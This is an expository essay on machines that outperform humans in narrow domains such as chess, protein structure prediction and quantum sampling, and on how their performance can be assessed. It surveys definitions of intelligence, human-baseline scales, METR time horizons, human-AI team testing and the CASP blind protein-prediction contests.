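# Machines that exceed humans in narrow domains, and how to assess them without a human benchmark

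## What it means to exceed humans where humans cannot follow

A narrow superhuman system is a machine that outperforms every human at one kind of task and may be poor at others. Chess engines are the best-known example. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and later engines are stronger still. But people still play chess, some for a living, and anyone who knows the rules can see who won a game against a machine. Even the engines' play is partly familiar. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned without human games, yet it arrived at openings that people had played for hundreds of years, as *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) points out.

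AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, which no unaided person can do. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of twenty common kinds, and its sequence is their order along the chain, written as a string of letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the protein's structure is the position of each atom in that shape. Much of what a protein does in the body depends on its structure. A chain of three hundred amino acids contains several thousand atoms that attract and repel one another, and a biochemist cannot work out from the sequence where they will all end up. Structure prediction is therefore in a domain beyond direct human access, meaning a kind of task that unaided people cannot perform at any useful level, so there is no human score to compare with.

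### Three situations

A machine can be said to exceed humans when people perform a task worse than it does, when they cannot perform the task, or when they cannot check the result. Any one of these can be true without the other two.

In chess, people perform worse. They can still play, and they can still check who won. (Whether a particular move was the best one available is a harder matter, but nobody needs to know that to see a checkmate.)

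People cannot predict protein structures themselves, but they can often check a prediction. A laboratory can determine a protein's structure by experiment, for instance by passing X-rays through a crystal of it, and compare the measured positions of the atoms with the predicted ones, though this is slow and expensive.

Being unable to check a machine's work is not evidence that the machine is superior. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fifty-page mathematical proof, where confirming that the whole proof is valid may be infeasible but checking whether one disputed step follows from the step before is often manageable. Mathematicians write proofs of that length themselves, so a machine that writes one need not be any better than they are. A weak system that produces fifty pages of plausible argument full of mistakes leaves its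 readers with much the same difficulty as a brilliant one.

People cannot perform the task of a large quantum processor or check its result directly. The processor computes with qubits, the quantum counterpart of ordinary bits, which are always either 0 or 1. A qubit may be a tiny superconducting circuit or a single atom. Its state is a combination of 0 and 1, described by two numbers called amplitudes. If the amplitudes are *a* and *b*, a measurement gives 0 with probability |*a*|² and 1 with probability |*b*|², and the two probabilities add up to 1. The state of several qubits has one amplitude for every possible string of 0s and 1s, which makes 4 amplitudes for two qubits, 1,024 for ten and about 10¹⁵ for fifty.

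A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations that changes these amplitudes. The processor runs the circuit and measures the qubits, which gives one string of 0s and 1s, and many runs give a sample of strings. Checking the sample directly requires calculating the probabilities that the circuit should produce. For a large enough circuit, people can't do that calculation, and as far as anyone knows, ordinary computers can't either.

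A quantum processor runs a program that its users wrote and has learned nothing from data, so it is not an artificial intelligence. It belongs beside AlphaFold because, with both, it is hard to tell whether the machine has done a task well when nobody can do the task.

### From the ultraintelligent machine to Level 5

Older terms for machines that surpass people described general systems rather than narrow ones. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument depends on the word "all". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. A machine that surpasses people only at chess would not start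 this sequence because it would not be better than people at designing machines.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) kept the definition broad but loosened it slightly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote him as defining a superintelligence as one that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". That is still the usual sense of the term. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines artificial superintelligence as a general system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. Bostrom also observed, in a passage Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, that many machines and animals are already superhuman in narrow domains, such as calculators at arithmetic, chess programs at chess, and bats at interpreting sonar.

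The bat and the calculator are different kinds of example, since people do arithmetic but hardly use sonar at all. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 description of narrow AI, which the same paper quotes, leaves out abilities like the bat's, because it covers systems that perform a specific function "that once required human intelligence to perform". Structure prediction also fits that description badly, because human intelligence on its own never performed it.

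*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) gives narrow superhuman systems their own category. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks.) The paper rates systems on both performance and generality, so a system can rank at the top for performance and at the bottom for generality. Its performance levels for narrow systems are as follows.

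| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems given as examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
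| 5, Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish |

Morris and colleagues place two chess-playing programs and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, at Level 5. They justify AlphaFold's place by saying that it performs above the level of the world's top scientists, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats the classification for the same reason. The comparison is looser than it sounds because scientists who predicted structures before AlphaFold also used programs, so AlphaFold mostly surpassed other software and the people who ran it.

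Morris and colleagues measure percentiles against adults who have the relevant skill, just as one would test English writing only against people fluent in English. For a task that nobody can do, that group is empty. Morris and colleagues anticipate this and stipulate that a system with a skill qualitatively different from human skills outperforms all humans by definition, giving communication with animals as a possible example. This is consistent, but it leaves the top level with little use as a measure. A program that understood one whale call in ten would reach Level 5, as would one that understood nearly all of them. The scale would not show the difference between them, which anyone relying on the programs would want to know.

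### Human baselines

Where people can do a task, evaluators can avoid this difficulty by measuring a human baseline, which is how well people perform the task under the same conditions as the machine. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes how to collect one. A large sample of people completes the same tasks as the machine, with the same instructions, response format and tools. The evaluators then calculate what percentage of the sample the machine outperforms.

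A machine's rank against humans depends on which humans are sampled. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas the Levels of AGI scheme specifies people who have the skill. A mediocre chess program would rank much higher in the representative group than among tournament players. Neither procedure quite supports the claim that a machine outperforms *every* human, which requires a comparison with the best performer alive. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the highest score in the sample, and noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Chess largely avoids this problem because the strongest players are well known and have played against machines.

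A human baseline also shows only how well people perform. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess compared with other people but bad at it compared with the best programs. In a domain that humans cannot access directly, even the comparison with people is missing. Burnell and colleagues concede that machines already have capabilities of this sort. Their example is LiDAR perception, which uses laser light to measure distances, and their framework does not yet cover it.

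### The anthropocentric predicament

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys (2008) argued that humans are no longer the superior authorities in a growing number of scientific fields. He used the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the problem of how people can understand and evaluate computational methods that go beyond their own abilities. Most earlier philosophy of science had assumed that people carry out the science and hold the resulting knowledge. Humphreys distinguished a hybrid scenario, in which people deal with science that machines partly carry out, from a fully automated one. He limited his argument to the hybrid scenario because he expected science to be in it in the near term.

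Much of the predicament comes from what Humphreys calls epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the elements of the process that matter for justifying its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys holds that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to people, because the calculations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or follow. He acknowledges a parallel with large collaborations, in which no single member understands all of the work, but he thinks the opacity there has a different source.

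Humphreys was answering Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who held that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. They compared a simple pendulum, which has a tractable model, with a double pendulum, whose equations have to be solved numerically on a computer. They argued that the terms of the equations refer to the world in the same way in both cases, so nothing of philosophical interest has changed. Humphreys replied that the meaning of an equation is different from its application to a real system. With the double pendulum, people cannot follow the steps between the equation and the prediction.

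He seems right about that, but people can sometimes check the result of an opaque process. Nobody can follow every position that a chess engine examines, but the checkmate is still visible. Humphreys mentions a similar, older question about whether users of a scientific instrument must know what happens inside it to know that its display represents something real. The problem is worst when humans can inspect neither the process nor the result, as with a large quantum circuit.

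### Four jobs that people do in an evaluation

In an ordinary test of an AI system, people write the questions and the answer key, grade the responses, and judge how difficult the questions are. The key may differ from the ground truth, which is the correct answer whether or not anyone knows it. If the key contains an arithmetic mistake, a machine that gives the correct answer loses a mark.

Marro and colleagues describe a "post-comprehension regime", in which the usual kind of benchmark can no longer measure significant improvement in the leading language models. They list four conditions, one for each of the four jobs, and any one of them is enough for the regime to apply. Each condition can hold while people still manage the other three jobs.

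- People cannot reliably write questions at the frontier of what the systems can do. On a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic from 2021, a model took roughly three years to pass 90%. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics contest, xAI's model Grok-3 scored 93.3% on arrival. The setters of the contest knew the answers and could mark the scripts, but their problems had stopped separating strong models from stronger ones. (They write for school students, so the score does not prove that nobody could have written harder problems.)
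- People cannot obtain the ground truth, or cannot verify a reference answer that a model proposes. A protein whose structure no laboratory has determined is an example. Posing the question takes a line of letters, and comparing two sets of atomic positions is routine arithmetic, but there is nothing yet to compare the prediction with.
- People cannot grade a response as a whole. A new fifty-page proof of a theorem already known to be true is a case in point: the statement is clear and its truth is settled, and the evaluators still cannot say whether this proof establishes it.
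- People cannot tell a difficult question from a defective one. Suppose that every system gives the same "wrong" answer to a question. The question may be hard, or its wording may allow a second reading that the author missed, on which the systems are right.

Software can do part of this work. A proof checker, for example, can confirm every line of a proof in a formal language, however long. Marro and colleagues accept that such tools help but argue that the problem remains, because someone must still understand how the tool behaves and make sure its input is well specified. Someone using a proof checker, for instance, has to know that the formal statement it confirmed is the theorem they meant.

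## Whether narrow superhuman skill is intelligence, and what scale could measure it

AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than any person can, and it can do nothing else. Whether this makes it intelligent depends partly on how we define the word. People who define intelligence differently also test machines differently, and some of their tests need no human scores.

### Skill and learning

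In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a task is good evidence of intelligence in a person but poor evidence of it in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using general abilities that are useful for many other tasks. The player's skill is therefore evidence of those abilities. A chess program's strength may instead come from its programmers' knowledge of the game or from an enormous number of practice games. Chollet says developers can "buy" skill by building in prior knowledge or adding training data.

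He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. The definition takes account of the system's built-in knowledge, its experience, and how far new situations differ from those it has met. If two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, the more intelligent one is the one that began with less knowledge of such games and needed less practice.

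AlphaFold shows little intelligence by this definition. DeepMind designed it for proteins and trained it on proteins, and it cannot take up a different task. Chollet would presumably credit the intelligence to the researchers, since he complains that people confuse the intelligence of a chess program's creators with the program.

He still accepts performance at a task as the right measure when that task, exactly as specified, is all that anyone wants from a system. A biochemist who needs a protein's structure has no reason to care whether AlphaFold could learn chess, but does have reason to care how well it handles proteins unlike those in its training data. A high average score may be misleading for such proteins, because skill that came from data may not extend beyond the data.

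Chollet's definition is hard to apply because it requires working out how much a system knew at the start, and people start with a good deal of knowledge from evolution. Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), relies on knowledge as close as possible to what people have from birth, so that people and machines can compete fairly. This makes humans the reference point again, as Chollet intended, since he offers ARC as a measure of human-like intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5% on the first version of the test. By Chollet's argument, the score is not enough to establish how intelligent the model is, because training data may account for part of it.

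### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence more broadly, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. On this view, AlphaFold has some intelligence, for one kind of goal. They deny that intelligence lies on a single line from less to more, because there are many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others. Someone could list every type of task, give each a weight and add up the scores, but different weights that were about as plausible could produce a very different ranking.

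Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe typical human intelligence as "familiar" and that of machines as "strange". A strange intelligence may outperform everyone at one task and then make a mistake that few people would make. Their main example is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Researchers can make it mislabel a picture with changes too small for people to see. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 indicated that classifiers respond consistently to features of the image that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer this interpretation to that of critics, who took the errors as proof that classifiers understand nothing. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from those that people lack general intelligence.

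The paper builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which far exceed people in some respects and fall well short of them in others. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to the concept of savant syndrome, from which the name comes.) Schneider uses chatbots as her examples to argue against the expectation that AI will become roughly like a human before it becomes superhuman. A chatbot that overcame its weaknesses would still have to lose some of its strengths to resemble an ordinary person. AlphaFold fits the idea less well, because Schneider contrasts chatbots with the more specific, calculator-like intelligence of programs that play chess or Go.

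If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, a ridiculous mistake does not show that a system is generally weak, nor does an excellent score on one kind of task show that it is generally strong. A defender of a single scale could reply that abilities may rise and fall together, in which case one number would lose little. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this, since they claim only that a single number discards a great deal where the correlations are weak. AlphaFold is a very clear case of weak correlation. A better reply is that the weights given to different abilities need not reflect anyone's preference if mathematics can supply them.

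### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to supply such weights in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start by defining intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. In chess, for instance, the environment could reward winning. Legg and Hutter require the total reward in any environment to be at most 1.

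They write the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit description gives about one in a million.

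Legg and Hutter need unequal weights of some kind because there are infinitely many environments. They favour simple ones because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers but gives 58 as the next one, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

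Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence does not refer to human performance. The environment supplies the reward, and each environment's weight depends on program length, so an agent could have a score even in environments where every human would fail. The formula also ranks agents differently from a chess rating. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence, because chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, usually picks the best one and sometimes picks at random. AlphaFold would presumably score no higher than Deep Blue.

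Nobody can calculate these scores, because confirming that a program is the shortest one for something requires knowing what every shorter program produces. Some programs never stop, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the formula as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly, and proposes a substitute. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) mentions another possibility, replacing K with Leonid Levin's Kt complexity, which also counts a program's running time.

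Another objection would remain even if K were computable, because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. They answer that the choice of machine hardly matters. Any universal computer can simulate any other with a translation program, so changing the machine lengthens a description by at most the length of the translator, whatever is being described. In an earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they pick one machine and keep to it.

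But a fixed number of bits can make a large difference to the weights. Ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand, and a hundred bits by about 10³⁰. The effect is worst for the simple environments that dominate the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which lists the reference machine among the measure's problems, notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but those at or below 100 almost completely determine the result. Someone who wanted AlphaFold to rank highly could design a reference machine that describes the protein task in one bit, which would give that task half of the available weight.

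Legg and Hutter would call such a machine unreasonable, and they expect the translators between reasonable machines to be short. One of their suggestions, which *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats, is to use the universal machine with the fewest internal states. That would exclude the machine built for AlphaFold, but somebody still has to choose this convention, so a weaker form of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection still applies. Legg and Hutter have reduced the choice of a weight for every task to the choice of one machine, which seems to be real progress.

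### Measuring the speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unachievable, because no system with finite resources can do well in such a vast range of environments. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning algorithm is best for every problem. They also deny that human intelligence is general. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that a human brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little time, memory or data, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

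They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as the aim of AI research. A system with this property could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition, as they acknowledge, but they reject his view that human intelligence should be the benchmark. They argue that human baselines are "ultimately orthogonal" to the route to superhuman ability, since systems that improve by playing against themselves or searching in simulation can surpass people without imitating them.

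Dropping the human reference points is difficult. Half of the definition is about exceeding humans, which nobody can confirm without measuring what humans do. The other half depends on which tasks are useful, and Goldfeder and colleagues do not define usefulness. A more serious problem is that measuring how fast a system learns means timing how long it takes to reach some standard, so the evaluator must be able to tell when the system has reached it. If a system took two days to learn to predict protein structures, someone would still have to find out how good its predictions were after two days. In a domain that humans cannot access directly, measuring adaptation therefore requires measuring skill, which was the original difficulty.

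### Scales built on human populations

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to keep people as the reference but choose them better. They object to claims of "human-level" performance based on whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students. They propose scales for 18 capabilities and kinds of knowledge, on which a question's level is −log(*p*), where *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. They fit the base of the logarithm separately for each scale. With base 10, a tenth of humanity can answer a question at level 1, and a thousandth can answer one at level 3.

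Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues took questions from five public sources, including the school assessments PISA and TIMSS, and asked language models to estimate worldwide success rates from the known results and a description of who had taken the test. To check the method, they gave the models the results of a subgroup, such as the younger participants, and had them predict the results for all participants. On ICAR, a set of reasoning questions, the predictions were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true rates was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results had a correlation of about 0.83 with the overall results, so the models' adjustments seem to have made the TIMSS estimates worse. The check also covers only people who took each test, and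 extrapolating from them to the whole world is a much larger step.

The scale cannot compare narrow superhuman systems on tasks that no human can do, because it puts all such tasks at the same level. There are about eight billion people, so with base 10 a question that exactly one person alive could answer is at about level 9.9. If nobody could answer it, *p* is zero and the level is infinite. Predicting a large protein's structure unaided and sampling from a large quantum circuit would both be at this infinite level.

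A scale based on how few people succeed at a task cannot rank tasks that nobody can do. Romero and colleagues could reply with their comparison to the foot, which was taken from the human body but can measure things of any length. The foot can do this, however, because lengths add up. Their scales also include written rubrics that grade how demanding a question is, and one could try to extend these to harder questions. But when Romero and colleagues compared the rubrics with estimated human results, the fitted base was about 32 for the volume of material in a question and about 1 for comprehension. If the size of a rubric step varies this much where human data exist, there is little reason to trust the spacing beyond the range of those data.

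METR, an organization that tests AI models, uses human time as its unit. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. To estimate this, evaluators run the model on tasks of known length, fit a curve to its success rate and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Romero and colleagues consider this more meaningful than a comparison with an average score, but point out that the people who set the times are a very particular sample.

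Time horizons have outgrown the tasks used to measure them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported horizons of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for its GPT-5, from 2025. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR said its June figures were not robust either.

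METR could extend the scale with longer tasks by paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one. But the scale cannot include a task that no skilled person could finish, however long they worked, because there would be no human completion time to record.

### Testing people and machines together

In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose testing how much more a person can achieve with a machine than without it. Most benchmarks compare a machine alone with a person alone, which Kulveit and colleagues think encourages developers to build replacements for people. They suggest starting with real software problems and four groups: people alone, the machine alone, people working with the machine in real time, and people handing work back and forth with it. The measures would include the number of problems solved, how often people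 were right to accept or overrule the machine's suggestions, and whether people had become better at working unaided.

Testing a machine alone and testing it in a team with people can give different results. Kulveit and colleagues cite Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who found in 2021 that making a system as accurate as possible on its own can make the team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the system will be wrong. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to keep tests of machines alone as a quick first screen and add team tests for systems close to release.

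Testing teams avoids one difficulty with AlphaFold, because evaluators can compare what biochemists accomplish with and without the program even though the unaided score is zero. They still need a way to judge those accomplishments, such as checking whether a drug designed from a predicted structure works. The result also depends on the biochemists' skill at working with AI, which Kulveit and colleagues name as a particularly important confounding variable. A poor team score could reflect inexperienced users as easily as a poor program.

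### How much room there is above human performance

All of these scales leave open how far a machine could surpass people. In chess the gap has turned out to be large, but it need not be large in every domain. No person or machine, however intelligent, can predict fair coin tosses correctly more than half the time in the long run.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that some tasks people care about, such as forecasting political events, have a low ceiling of this kind. If chance determines much of the outcome and trained people already use most of the available information, even an ideal forecaster would beat them only slightly.

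Kaj Sotala considers a more general version of this argument in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016). He quotes Neil Lawrence, who holds that errors accumulate as a forecast reaches further ahead, until more computing power no longer helps, and that this limits how intelligent anything can be. Sotala accepts that there are limits to prediction but sees no reason to think people are close to them. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on a modest supply of energy, and it would be a coincidence if these constraints stopped evolution just where further intelligence ceased to be useful. He also cites the psychologist Gary Klein's estimate that people's mental simulations involve only about three causal factors, whereas computer models can have thousands of variables.

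His evidence from forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers estimated the probabilities of world events. The organizers used Brier scores, on which 0 is perfect and constant guesses of 50% earn 0.5. At the end of the first year, the best participants, the "superforecasters", scored 0.25, against 0.37 for the others. They were also more accurate 300 days before an event than the others were 100 days before. So it was possible to do considerably better than ordinary forecasters. But by the end of the second year, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 0.07, so a perfect forecaster could beat them by only 0.07 on similar questions, less than the gap of 0.12 between the two groups a year earlier.

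These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view for questions about the next few months. They are inconclusive for longer forecasts, where the scores are worse and nobody knows how much of the error is chance. Sotala points out that the apparent limit on accuracy can rise as methods improve. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory of the atmosphere, and anyone who estimated the limit from those early forecasts would have set it much too low.

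## Blind tests against nature: protein structures and weather

When nobody can do a task, it is sometimes still possible to check a machine's answers against measurements. Researchers can compare a predicted protein structure with the results of laboratory experiments, and meteorologists can compare a forecast for next week with the weather that occurs. These comparisons are most convincing in a blind test, in which no participant knows the answers when making predictions.

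### How CASP works

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a blind test of methods for predicting the structures of proteins and related molecules. It has taken place every two years since 1994 and relies on the delay between solving a structure and publishing it. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and the organizers' website (CASP, 2026) describe the procedure.

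1. Laboratories that have solved a structure, or are about to, offer it as a target before they publish it. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, they can do this by ticking a box when they deposit the structure in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures.
2. The organizers release the sequence but not the structure. In 2026 they released targets from late April until the end of July.
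3. Research groups submit predicted structures, called models, before a deadline. A group normally submits up to five models for each target and names the one it trusts most as its first.
4. Independent assessors compare the models with the experimental structures. They may not compete in the part of CASP that they assess, and competitors may not contact them directly.
5. The organizers publish the results and hold a conference. A group that has not described its method in writing cannot give a talk there.

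More than 100 groups took part in the sixteenth round, CASP16, in 2024. They submitted over 120,000 models for more than 150 targets.

Because the structures are unpublished, no program can have trained on them, and no researcher can adjust a program until its output fits. The organizers can also make the test harder by asking laboratories for proteins of a kind that the programs got wrong last time. Unlike the setters of a mathematics contest, they don't need to know how to do the task themselves.

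A protein structure can serve as a blind target only once, because it then enters the Protein Data Bank and later programs may train on it. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, a 2026 comparison of prediction programs, reused 18 targets from CASP16. Readers of such a comparison have to check when each program's training data end, which was unnecessary in 2024, when the targets were still blind.

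### The GDT_TS score

CASP's traditional measure of a model's accuracy is GDT_TS, which stands for "global distance test, total score". A computer lays the model over the experimental structure so that they match as well as possible. It then measures how far one particular carbon atom in each amino acid is from its experimental position. GDT_TS is the mean of four percentages, which are the shares of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 ångströms apart.)

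Suppose that 60% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8. The score is then

(60 + 80 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 83.75

The score gives partial credit for near misses, because an amino acid within 1 ångström counts towards all four percentages and one that is 5 ångströms off counts towards only the last. A stricter version, GDT_HA, uses limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If 35% of the amino acids in the example were within 0.5 ångströms, GDT_HA would be (35 + 60 + 80 + 95) / 4 = 67.5.

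GDT_TS can give a low score to a mostly correct model of a large protein. If a protein has two equal halves joined by a hinge, and a model gets both halves exactly right but the hinge angle wrong, aligning one half with the experimental structure leaves the other out of place, and the score may fall to about 50. The assessors therefore divide proteins into domains, compact parts that fold more or less independently, and usually score each domain separately. Yuan and colleagues scored neighbouring domains together only if most groups had predicted their relative orientation correctly. This is reasonable for comparing groups, but it means that a common mistake about how domains fit together does not lower the domain scores.

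The scoring rule can matter as much as the prediction. *PRETZEL* (2026), a benchmark for cyclic peptides (short chains of amino acids closed into a ring), includes a check on 17 peptides, each attached to a larger protein. The program HighFold3 had a median error of 1.02 ångströms on them, but only 0.21 ångströms under the rule its developers had used. That rule aligns each predicted peptide with its experimental structure and ignores the attached protein, so a peptide with the right shape in the wrong place counts as correct.

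### Results from CASP14 to CASP17

DeepMind entered AlphaFold2, the second version of its program, in CASP14 in 2020. The organizers say many models of single proteins in that round were about as accurate as experiments. Models of complexes, which are groups of proteins attached to one another, improved greatly in CASP15 in 2022. The organizers say the CASP16 results suggest a plateau.

By CASP16, predictions of single protein domains had little room left to improve. Yuan and colleagues report that for every domain, at least one submitted model got the fold, or overall shape, right. The main phase had 74 scored units from 42 targets. Because this result counts only the best model for each unit, it doesn't show that any one program got every fold right. Most groups failed on one target, a fragment of a protein from a bird virus. The laboratory had cut the protein partway through its second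 domain, and the leftover piece apparently folded back against the first domain. Most models showed it as a long helix pointing outwards, probably because AlphaFold and similar programs respond too little when part of a sequence is missing. The Wallner group, which generated a very large number of candidates, got four of its five models right.

DeepMind released AlphaFold3 as a web service at the start of CASP16. Elofsson (2025) entered its predictions with as little human intervention as possible and reported the results in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*. Its first models of single domains had an average GDT_TS of 87.1, against about 85.5 for AlphaFold2. On complexes, its DockQ score was 0.53, against 0.46 for a standard version of AlphaFold2. DockQ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how accurately a predicted structure shows the surfaces where proteins meet.

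But the advantage on complexes disappeared when Elofsson compared AlphaFold3 with MassiveFold, which runs AlphaFold2 thousands of times with different settings and selects from the results. Much of the apparent progress could therefore be achieved by running the old program more often. Elofsson leaves open whether AlphaFold3 would have benefited equally from more attempts, though he has found that it does for antibodies. A fair comparison must give both systems about the same number of attempts, or at least state how many each had.

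Programs did much worse on some other kinds of target. CASP's organizers call complexes of antibodies with the molecules they bind a major failure area. Part of the reason is that AlphaFold2 compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species to infer which parts are close to each other. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. An antibody and the virus it attacks have no long shared history of such paired mutations, and *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* attributes AlphaFold2's lower accuracy on these complexes to the missing signal.

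The organizers also found that predictions of how small molecules attach to proteins often fell short of experimental accuracy. Predicting the structure of RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, was even harder. AlphaFold3 averaged 0.46 for single RNA chains on TM-score, another measure on which 1 is perfect. When Elofsson used it to predict complexes of several RNA chains, 309 of its 420 models had chains that overlapped in space, which is physically impossible.

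CASP17, in 2026, concentrated on these weaknesses. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects among their results. The article is based on information from the supercomputer centre and gives ranks but no accuracy scores.

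A rank in CASP is a poor measure of accuracy. In CASP16, Yuan and colleagues ranked groups by z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a model is above or below the average submission. If the average score on a target is 85 and the standard deviation is 4, a model that scores 89 has a z-score of 1. If the average is 40 and the standard deviation is still 4, a poor model that scores 44 also has a z-score of 1. The first place for immune complexes therefore does not show whether anyone can now predict them well.

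### Experts, servers and general-purpose models

No unaided person can compete in CASP, but it compares people who use programs with programs that run on their own. It divides competitors into expert groups and automatic servers. A server receives a sequence and has to return its models without help, typically within three days. Experts have longer, and can choose their programs, alter the inputs and reject models that look wrong. CASP16's single-protein category had 125 expert groups and 36 servers. Partway through the 2026 season, 195 expert groups and 74 servers had registered (CASP, 2026). CASP also publishes rankings for servers alone.

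Human judgement sometimes helps. One CASP16 target was part of the very long, thin tail fibre of a virus that infects bacteria. AlphaFold3 and a standard version of AlphaFold2 both tended to predict a bent shape. The MULTICOM team knew that such fibres are usually straight, so they modelled the protein as three overlapping segments and joined them. Their second attempt was much better than their first, which had been bent.

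Elofsson, however, found no significant benefit from his own judgement. He generated extra AlphaFold3 models, chose among them partly by eye, and entered his choices as a second set of predictions, which were no better overall than the automatic ones.

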